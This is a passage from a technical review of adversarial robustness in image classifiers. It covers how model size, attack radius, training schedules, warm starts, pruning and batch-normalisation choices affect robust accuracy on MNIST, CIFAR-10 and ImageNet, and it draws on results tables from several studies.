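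Two rounds of pooling shrink a 28-by-28-pixel image to 7 by 7, so the hidden layer of the smallest network has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 weights, or about 12,500, which is nearly all the weights in the network. Each doubling of the width multiplies this number by four. Two doublings bring it to around 200,000, the parameter count at which Bubeck and Sellke placed the jump in robust accuracy. Two more doublings give the network that Mądry and colleagues tested most thoroughly, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units. It scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. On MNIST, a network seems either to fail almost completely at this radius or to do well, with little in between.

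Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where the same large network reached 99.2% with vanilla training. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10. The ResNet with layers ten times wider reached 95.2% with vanilla training, while the PGD-trained network that kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD scored 87.3% on clean images. For any fixed attack, larger networks had lower loss on adversarial examples.

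Networks trained with FGSM at these radii instead learned to recognise the one-step examples, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller radii, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM finds examples similar to PGD's and is a reasonable substitute for it. Comparisons of model size that rely on one-step attacks are therefore more trustworthy at small radii.

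### Deeper networks on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) ran the largest test of depth. They trained residual networks of 152 to 638 layers on only adversarial ImageNet images. The radius was 16/255, and each training attack took 30 steps of 1/255 towards a random wrong label. The test attack was also targeted and took 2,000 steps.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
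|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Elsewhere in their paper, Xie and Yuille report a clean accuracy of 68.7% for the deepest network, which conflicts with their table. Both figures support the same trend. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under vanilla training, which gained little beyond 200 layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks that are deep by ordinary standards still underfit adversarial images.

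Deeper networks also regained some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Between 152 and 338 layers, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks rose by 3.3 points, and the gap to vanilla training narrowed by nearly 3 points. Still, a vanilla network of 152 layers scored 78.9%, far above the best adversarially trained one.

Xie and Yuille also trained the 152-layer network against a weaker attack, with 5 steps of four levels each at the same radius. Its clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.9%, almost as high as that of the 638-layer network, but its robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 37.8%. Making the network about four times deeper, by contrast, improved both.

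A change to batch normalisation improved robust accuracy more than adding 186 layers did. During testing, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Using these averages during the last ten passes through the training data as well raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

Adding clean images to the training data, with shared normalisation layers, cut robust accuracy from 39.2% to 20.9%. Using separate layers for clean and adversarial images raised it to 38.3%. The problem would not have shown up in a test with only 10 attack steps, where the network trained on both with shared layers scored 56.2% and the one trained only on adversarial images scored 52.5%.

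This failure depended on the radius. At 8/255, a network trained on the mixture stayed robust even with shared normalisation. Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and adversarial images differ less at a smaller radius, so one set of layers can handle both more easily. Some of the harm from a large radius may therefore come from the normalisation layers, and separating them could remove that harm without enlarging the network.

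### Wider networks can be more accurate but less stable

The experiments so far suggest that more capacity helps, at least with the right training. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), separates robustness into two parts and finds that width improves one and worsens the other.

Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, no permitted change can alter. An image counts towards robust accuracy if it is stable in this sense and the network labels it correctly. In practice, a PGD attack searches for changes that alter the label but cannot check every permitted change, so the measured stability is somewhat too high. Stability alone does not make a network good, since the MNIST networks that gave every image the same label were perfectly stable.

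The two parts correspond to two terms in the training loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second, weighted by λ, is the extra loss that an attack can cause. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, which leaves the min-max objective, and λ = 0.5 gives clean and adversarial images equal weight. TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the second term with a measure of how much the network's predictions differ between the clean and altered images.

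Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with widths of 1, 5 and 10 times a base design. They ran each experiment three times and tested with 20-step PGD at the same radius. The averages for TRADES, first at the customary λ of 6 and then at the best λ for each width, were:

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
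| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, clean accuracy rose with width while stability fell. The gain outweighed the loss from width 1 to 5, but the two roughly cancelled from 5 to 10, and robust accuracy fell slightly. The min-max objective showed the same pattern, with robust accuracies of 48.0%, 50.9% and 50.1% at widths 1, 5 and 10.

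Part of the fall in stability is less worrying than it looks, because stability also counts wrong predictions that do not change under attack. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images with these stable mistakes. At λ = 6, this share was 21.5% for the narrowest network and 13.1% for the widest, a larger drop than the fall in stability. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the stable share was 62.7% at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10, so the wide network was no easier to attack on those images. With the min-max objective, however, the stable share of correctly classified images fell from 62.1% to 58.5%. Width therefore seems to make correct predictions more fragile under some training objectives but not others.

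Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. The extra loss from an attack is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss inside the ball. They considered very wide, fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. For such a network with width m and depth H, they proved that the slope is at most of the order of

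$$\sqrt{mH}$$

This is an upper limit, so it allows wide networks to be less stable without showing that they are. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded the largest slope found during the attack in TRADES training on CIFAR-10, and it was generally larger in wider networks.

Under the law of robustness, small networks must be steep if they fit noisy data, which seems to conflict with the result of Wu and colleagues. But the law concerns the smoothest fit that any network of a given size could achieve, whereas their result concerns networks that training has moved only a little from a random start. A large network may be able to represent a smooth function and still not learn one. Taken literally, a slope that grows with √m would require a radius that shrinks as 1/√m to keep the bound on the extra loss constant. This is the reverse of the rule of thumb that larger networks can take larger radii.

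### A heavier penalty for wider networks

Wu and colleagues kept the radius at 8/255 and gave the stability term more weight in wider networks. The best value of this weight, λ, for TRADES rose from 9 at width 1 to 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. In the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. At width 1, the same change lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points. Earlier researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which would have made large networks look worse than they were.

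The exact optima are uncertain because robust accuracy changes slowly around them. At width 1, λ values of 6, 9 and 12 all gave accuracies between 47.8% and 48.0%. The evidence that wider networks need a larger λ is stronger. With the min-max objective, the best λ was 1.25, 1.75 and 2 for the three widths, from narrowest to widest. Wu and colleagues tried no value above 2, so the widest network might have gained from a heavier penalty. On CIFAR-100, the widest network improved from 30.5% to 33.0% when λ rose from 6 to 18, while the narrowest did slightly better at 6. DenseNets, which have a different design, also needed a larger λ when they were wider.

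Trying many values of λ on a large network is expensive. Width Adjusted Regularization, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, tunes λ on a thin network and records the ratio ζ between the clean loss and the extra loss from attacks at the end of training. When a wider network is in training, the program updates λ after each batch:

$$\lambda_t = \max\big(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\,(\zeta - l_{\text{nat}}/l_{\text{rob}}),\; 0\big)$$

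Here $l_{\text{nat}}$ is the clean loss, $l_{\text{rob}}$ is the extra loss, and α, set to 0.1, controls the speed of adjustment. If the extra loss is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio drops below ζ and λ increases. For the network of width 10, this procedure gave λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5% in 50 GPU hours, including the time to tune the thin network. Trying six values of λ by hand took 192 GPU hours and gave 56.4%.

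At the best λ for each width, the three TRADES networks had almost the same stability, about 72%, and differed mainly in clean accuracy. This suggests that λ should be as high as each network can take without losing too much accuracy, and that wider networks can take a higher λ. Raising λ strengthens adversarial training by increasing the penalty for failures inside the ball, without changing the ball's radius. The best strength again rose with the size of the network.

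On ImageNet, doubling the width of a 50-layer network also lowered stability, but the gain in accuracy was much larger. With one-step training and λ = 1, robust accuracy rose from 38.3% to 51.7%. The narrow network was probably far too small for the task, so the loss of stability hardly mattered.

### Fitted relations between size, data and compute

Later studies trained many networks and fitted curves to the results. Most of these studies measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard also uses. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy tends to be about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack than under a PGD attack with many steps.

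Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and trained some networks with a million extra images from a generative model. They grouped the runs by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and fitted a power law to the best run in each group:

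$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.023, which would turn 60% into 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take nearly seven tenfold increases in computation. Such extrapolations are very rough because the exponent is rounded to two decimal places and the data cover only a hundredfold range of computation. The fit explains about three quarters of the variation.

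This law describes total computation, which grows with attack steps and training time as well as model size. Model size had a clearer effect when synthetic images were available. Without them, the choice of loss and the averaging of weights over training accounted for much of the difference, presumably because the larger networks had too little data to benefit from their size. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each configuration only once and could not reproduce a leading earlier result. They reached 59.9% instead of the published 63.6%, using what they believed were the same settings.

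Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effect of size from that of data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Seven versions of the image generator supplied images of different quality. In its simplest form, for images of perfect quality, their fitted loss is

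$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that they fitted. The loss combines clean and attacked images in the manner of TRADES. Extra parameters reduce the first term and extra images the second, while E remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both E and B.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. Training takes about 7,822ND operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product ND. Along that line, a one per cent increase in N requires a one per cent decrease in D, and the loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

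$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Solving for N shows that the best size grows in proportion to

$$\text{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

For good synthetic images, the exponent relating the best network size to computation was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on the fitting method. With a hundred times the computation, the network should therefore be roughly ten times larger and trained on roughly ten times as many images. For the poorest images, the exponent was 0.73, so more of the computation should go into a larger network, because further images of that quality add little.

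According to this relation, some leading networks had been too large for their training data. A network half the optimal size would need only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images, using as much computation as an earlier leading network of 267 million parameters. It scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Their best network, which was larger and trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7%, a record when they published it in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The best network of Mądry and colleagues scores about 44% on the same benchmark.

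Neither scaling study varied the radius. Bartoldson and colleagues used 8/255 throughout, and Debenedetti and colleagues changed only the number of steps, from 1 to 10. The fitted constants therefore include the effect of the radius. If the rule of thumb from the law of robustness held, size would matter only through the ratio N/ε², and the constant A would grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2\alpha}$. Repeating the fit at 4/255 would test this and show whether the best division of computation between size and data depends on the radius.

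### Attacked images that people also misread

The term E matters for the radius because neither model size nor data can reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% at 8/255, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. To find out why, three members of their team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

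The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid because they no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. Some had become ambiguous. In another 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy 96.5%. These figures are approximate because they come from the judgements of only three people, all from the same team, who knew what the study was about.

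This complicates the earlier conclusion, based on distances between images in a dataset, that common radii are safely below the point where classes overlap. Two photographs of different classes may differ by more than 2ε at some pixel, yet changing one of them by ε may make it look like something else. A classifier could still be perfectly robust in the formal sense, but it would have to label some images as horses even though people no longer see a horse in them.

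Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that training attacks also produce invalid images. If so, some training examples at a radius of 8/255 would have the wrong label. A larger network could memorise those labels without correcting them. A smaller radius should produce fewer such images, although the study did not test one. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little detail to keep an altered object recognisable. The same radius may therefore do less harm to larger photographs.

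### Size without adversarial training

Larger networks are not reliably more robust if they train only on clean images. When Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of networks trained this way, those of intermediate size had the highest ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones, and both the narrowest and the widest did worse. The researchers suggest that size may help until a network becomes large enough to overfit in some way.

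Mądry and colleagues found that widening networks trained without adversarial examples helped only against one-step attacks, and helped more at small radii. Without adversarial training, the benefit of a larger network can be small. Adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 raised its accuracy under a one-step attack at a radius of 2/255 from 30.8% to 33.5%, while adversarial training of the original network raised it to 73.5%.

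Stronger attacks further limit how much model size can help. Xie and Yuille took a 152-layer network trained on clean images and retrained only its normalisation layers on adversarial ones. Its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0%. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. Only the filters from adversarial training were useful for both kinds of image.

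The large MNIST network gives the clearest comparison of training methods because its size stays the same. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, its accuracy under FGSM was 6.4% after training on clean images and 95.6% after PGD training. The network had enough capacity to be robust in both cases, but training on clean images did not optimize for robustness.

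## Whether small networks cannot fit strong attacks or training fails to find the fit

A small network might fail at a large radius because no setting of its weights is robust at that radius, or because a robust setting exists but training does not find it. If capacity is the limit, no training method will help, and the designer has to enlarge the network or reduce the radius. If optimisation is the limit, the same network should succeed at the same radius with a better starting point, learning rate or schedule.

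One successful training run is enough to prove that a network of a given size can represent a robust classifier, but a failed run is only weak evidence that it can't, because another training method might have worked. In the three-point example, geometry proves that no straight line can classify the points robustly once ε reaches 0.5, but nobody has a comparable proof for an image classifier of practical size.

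Small networks also fall short in two ways. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues collapsed, predicting the same class for every image. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network of Wu and colleagues trained normally but ended about eight points less robust than the widest. Poor optimisation could cause the collapse even if limited capacity causes the gap in robustness.

### How a large radius weakens the first gradients

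Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the radius changes the loss as a function of the network's weights. One of their illustrations has a single input, x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Ordinary training lowers this loss by making θ negative. An attacker who can move x by ε will choose 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the slope of the loss is half the input, so it differs on the two sides:

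$$\text{just above zero: } \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{just below zero: } \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}$$

If training starts at θ = 0, the slope of the loss just below zero determines how fast it progresses. Without an attack, this slope is 0.5. At ε = 0.6 it is 0.2, so the first updates are less than half as large, although the best θ is still negative. At ε = 1.2 it is −0.1, and the loss rises in both directions. Training then stays at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

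For linear classifiers with any number of classes, Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough radius always makes zero weights optimal. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but the usual random starting weights are close to zero, so a deep network also starts near a classifier that ignores its input. Liu and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 through its first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10. At larger radii, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly. Networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

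The slope in the one-weight example also jumps by ε as θ passes zero, because the attacker switches from one end of the ball to the other. Liu and colleagues showed that this can happen in general. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients of the adversarial loss can differ by as much as

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the input, respectively. Only the first term vanishes as the two weight settings approach each other. A tiny update to the weights can therefore abruptly change the worst-case image, and the gradient with it.

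This affects the end of training more than the beginning. In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradients nearly vanished with clean training but stayed larger at larger radii, so the weights had not settled. Liu and colleagues also moved the trained weights slightly in opposite directions along the line of sharpest curvature and attacked the images again. The two sets of perturbations were much less alike than when the weights were moved in a random direction. A large radius thus makes the early gradients small and the late ones erratic, so it is harder to find a learning rate that suits the whole run.

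### Why narrow networks get stuck more easily

These measurements compare radii but do not explain why size should matter. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on dead ReLU units, which output zero for every training image. An attack cannot change a dead unit's output, so adversarial training tends to favour such units.

If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive the same values for every image, so the network's output is constant. No gradient passes back through the dead layer, so the earlier layers stop learning and training cannot recover. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the network is narrow and the radius is large.

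A simple calculation suggests why width protects against a whole layer dying. If each unit died independently with probability one half, all the units in a layer of 4 would die in one run out of 16, while a layer of 64 would almost never lose them all. Real units do not die independently, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a network could need extra units to train successfully even if the finished classifier could work without them.

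### Raising the radius gradually

If the trouble lies in the early stages, training could begin with a small radius and increase it. The simplest schedule that Liu and colleagues tested is linear:

$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here d is the number of passes through the training data so far and D is the length of the schedule. With ε_max set to twice the target, the radius rises from zero to the target over the first half of the schedule, then stays there. They also tested a cosine schedule, which starts more slowly.

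Liu and colleagues tried both schedules on MNIST networks of several widths, with a target radius of 0.4 instead of the more common 0.3. A width factor w gives the network 2w and 4w filters in its two convolutional layers and 64w hidden units. At w = 16, the layers are the same size as in the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tested most thoroughly. At w = 4 and w = 2, training at a constant radius of 0.4 failed to converge. With either schedule, the same networks trained successfully and gave results that Liu and colleagues call competitive. They used the learning rate that worked best for a constant radius, so the comparison did not favour the schedules.

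This is the most direct evidence that optimisation rather than capacity caused some of the collapses. It also weakens one argument for the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with a jump in robust accuracy that came at around 200,000 parameters, at a radius of 0.3. The hidden layer holds most of the weights, about 50,000 of them at w = 2 and 200,000 at w = 4. If a network with about a quarter as many weights can learn at 0.4, the position of that jump depends at least partly on the training method. That makes the jump poor evidence for the law, though the law may still hold.

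The schedules made less difference in networks of ordinary size. Liu and colleagues obtained the following accuracies with a constant radius and with the linear schedule. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD at the target radius, with 50 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Target radius | Clean, constant | Clean, linear | Robust, constant | Robust, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
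| MNIST, w = 16 | 0.4 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 91.4% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 8/255 | 71.8% | 76.4% | 43.8% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by less than two points in each case. VGG, an older design without residual connections, gained nearly five points of clean accuracy. For the narrow MNIST networks, by contrast, whether they learned at all depended on the schedule. One would expect this difference if narrow networks are more likely to get stuck early.

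The MNIST accuracies under PGD are probably too high. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 80.4% for the constant-radius network and 83.0% for the network with the linear schedule. PGD can use gradients, so it should normally reduce accuracy at least as much. When it reduces accuracy less, the network's gradients are probably misleading, a problem called gradient masking. The network with the linear schedule was still more accurate under both attacks.

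Liu and colleagues also tried making only the updates gentler, by keeping the radius at 0.4 and raising the learning rate from zero over the first ten passes through the data. At the lowest final learning rate, this did worse than raising the radius gradually. At higher rates, the results varied widely between runs, and some runs failed to converge. The small early radius therefore seems to matter in itself.

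### Starting from weights trained at a smaller radius

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, changed the initial weights. When they started from random weights, the training loss hardly fell at radii above about 0.35 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They could not fix the MNIST training at 0.4 with a different random initialisation, two optimisers, batches of 16 to 10,000 images, other PGD settings or a ResNet-18, which they believed had all the capacity the task required.

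They then took a network already trained at radius 0.3 and continued training it at 0.4. After only five passes through the data, the network scored 98% on clean images and 90% under a 200-step PGD attack at 0.4. Starting from weights trained on clean images did not help, so the network needed some robustness before the radius increased.

On CIFAR-10, they started from a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 and continued for five passes at 16/255 or 32/255:

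| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Test radius 8/255 | Test radius 16/255 | Test radius 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The network in the top row never trained at the larger radii, so it was bound to do badly there. Training from random weights at a large radius is a more informative comparison. The loss hardly fell in that case, and because the network had the same design, its capacity cannot explain the failure.

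Even with the warm start, the classifier was of little use at 32/255. Its accuracy under attack was 16%, only slightly better than guessing among ten classes, and its clean accuracy fell from 87% to 33%. The extra training was short, untuned and without data augmentation, so a longer run might do better. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found that many successful attacks at 8/255 already made the labelled object unrecognisable. Such images are presumably much more common at four times that radius, and changing the starting weights would not correct their labels.

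To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. From a random start, the curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones, so gradient descent might not reach the low-loss region. When they started from the MNIST network trained at 0.3, the curve at the larger radius was close to convex. The loss at 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, which suggests that training passed only through networks that were already robust at 0.3. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because a straight line covers only a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions.

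Shaeiri and colleagues also raised the radius gradually from zero, by 0.01 after each pass. On MNIST this gave 91% at 0.4, about the same as the warm start. On CIFAR-10 they tried several schedules, and the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. The schedules of Liu and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10, but only up to 8/255. Raising the radius gradually is therefore not reliable at the largest radii.

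The two studies disagree about MNIST. Liu and colleagues trained a network at a constant radius of 0.4 from a random start and reached 91.4% accuracy under PGD, while Shaeiri and colleagues could not get such training to work at all. A likely reason is that Shaeiri and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, whereas Liu and colleagues used 0.0001. If so, training kept failing through dozens of changes because the learning rate it needed was just outside the range searched. Other failed runs could also result from an untested setting rather than a capacity limit.

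Apparent successes can also be misleading. Shaeiri and colleagues started training an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3 and then trained it at 0.5, where it scored 80% under the attack used in training. This cannot be real robustness, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey. An attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the accuracy to 30%, and one that used the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network trained at 0.4 withstood both attacks and several others, but the effect of Square Attack on the networks of Liu and colleagues suggests that its 90% accuracy at 0.4 could be an overestimate.

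Shaeiri and colleagues' results show that a network with enough capacity can fail because of where training starts, which makes capacity a less convincing default explanation for other failures. They did not repeat the warm start at several network sizes, so their results do not show that it would prevent a small network from failing. Liu and colleagues' results on narrow networks remain the better evidence on that question.

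### What pruning and distillation can prove

Pruning is another way to test the capacity of a small network, because it produces one without training it from scratch. It removes weights from a trained network, usually the least important ones, and the remaining weights are often trained further. If the pruned network is still robust at a given radius, that number of weights is enough to represent a classifier robust at that radius.

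Liu and colleagues argue that small networks often have good solutions that training at a constant radius does not find. To support this, they cite two 2019 papers, *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* and *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both*, as examples of obtaining small robust networks by pruning large ones.

The argument depends on what counts as small. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 units has 4,096 weights. Removing 15 of every 16 leaves 256, as many as in a full layer with 16 inputs and 16 units. But the pruned layer can still have 64 units, each connected to about four inputs. It computes a different range of functions from the narrow layer, so its robustness would not prove that the narrow layer can be robust. Pruning whole filters is a fairer test because it leaves an ordinary network with fewer filters.

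Pruning is also not an easy way around the law of robustness. Choosing which weights to keep gives a pruned network some extra freedom, but this adds only a logarithmic factor in the counting argument behind the law, as distillation does.

To separate the two explanations more clearly, an experimenter could prune a robust network, reset the remaining weights to random values, and retrain them at the full radius. The pruned network was robust before the reset, so a robust solution exists at that size, and a collapse in the second run would have to come from optimisation. Repeating the run with a gradually increasing radius would test whether a better schedule can find the solution without starting from a large network.

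Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, but the small network still has to learn its own weights. If it becomes robust, it must have had enough capacity, and the large network's outputs may have made the solution easier to find. If it does not, the cause could be either too little capacity or poor optimisation. Pruning partly avoids this ambiguity because it starts from weights that already work.

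### Catastrophic overfitting

As the radius grows, one-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy usually stays high, unlike in a collapsed network, which is equally inaccurate on clean and attacked images.

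For example, in *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested it at several radii. Its accuracy against FGSM was 91.3% at 5/255 but only 38.2% at 3/255, although the smaller perturbation should do less harm. Against PGD at 3/255, its accuracy was 0.2%.

One proposed explanation is that FGSM always moves a training image by the same distance, so the network can lower its training loss by becoming accurate at exactly that distance, while its loss rises sharply at points in between. PGD takes smaller steps and finds those points. A larger radius leaves more room between the image and the point where FGSM's single step lands.

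SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, varies the size of the step for each pixel value and shortens the steps when the loss surface becomes strongly curved. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with three other methods based on one-step attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under ten-step PGD, presumably at the training radius:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
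|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

All four methods worked at 4/255. MultiGrad's robust accuracy was about five points below that of N-FGSM and SORA at 8/255 and within about a point of theirs at 12/255. At 16/255 it lost all its robustness, while its clean accuracy rose slightly. The robust accuracy of N-FGSM and SORA also fell as the radius grew, but gradually, as one would expect when the test becomes harder. Their results show that MultiGrad failed at 16/255 because of the training method, not because the network was unable to fit attacks of that size. MultiGrad's results alone could not have shown this.

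The radii in the table do not limit the training perturbation for every method. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to 2ε and then takes a step of ε, without projecting back into the ball of radius ε. SORA adds noise of up to ε and takes steps of up to 2ε, also without projection. Both can therefore change a pixel by as much as 3ε during training, or 48 levels at a nominal radius of 16/255. These are the two methods that remained robust at 16/255, and because their training perturbations could exceed that radius, their success is hard to interpret as evidence about the radius itself.

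Teymourian and colleagues saw both kinds of failure at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They tried ten settings of AAER, a one-step method that adds penalties intended to prevent catastrophic overfitting. With six of them, the network labelled every image with the most common class, so its accuracy was 18.64% both on clean images and under PGD. With three others, accuracy was 82.3% on clean images and 32.6% under PGD. Changing only the settings of AAER, at a fixed radius, was therefore enough to turn a fairly robust classifier into a constant one. One setting of N-FGSM led to catastrophic overfitting, with 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under PGD. SORA reached 84.7% on clean images and 45.6% under PGD with an 18-layer residual network.

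The comparison across radii does not vary network size. Elsewhere, Teymourian and colleagues tested a much wider residual network and a small vision transformer, but these differ from the 18-layer network in design as well as size. It is therefore unclear whether small networks overfit catastrophically at smaller radii than large ones do. Until someone tests this on networks of the same design but different sizes, a sudden loss of robustness under one-step training is weak evidence that a network is too small for the radius.

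## ImageNet accuracy at four radii and eight model sizes

When the aim is clean accuracy, a network with a badly chosen radius can train without visible failure and still end up a few tenths of a percentage point less accurate than it would have been at another radius. Xie and colleagues measured such differences on ImageNet by training EfficientNet B0 to B7 with AdvProp at radii of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255.

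### One training step of AdvProp

A batch normalisation layer changes each value x in one of the network's channels to

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch. The network learns γ and β, the affine parameters, together with its other weights. AdvProp's auxiliary layers have their own values of all four quantities, and the method handles each batch in four steps:

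1. It attacks the clean images with PGD, using the auxiliary layers to compute the gradients.
2. It passes the clean images through the main layers and computes their loss.
3. It passes the adversarial images through the auxiliary layers and computes their loss.
4. It adds the two losses and updates the weights once.

The auxiliary layers make up only about 0.5% of B7's parameters during training, and AdvProp drops them afterwards.

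The separation is meant to keep clean and adversarial images from being normalized with the same statistics. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. An even mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a shared layer would give the clean images a mean of about −0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Separate layers would give both kinds of image a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

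Dropping the auxiliary layers also removes most of the resistance to attack. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with two sets of layers at a radius of 8/255. Through the auxiliary layers, the network scored 82.8% on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack. Through the main layers, which AdvProp keeps, it scored 94.9% and 0.1%. AdvProp's gains in clean accuracy are therefore consistent with defences still losing clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust networks have substantially lower clean accuracy than vanilla networks of the same or a similar architecture.

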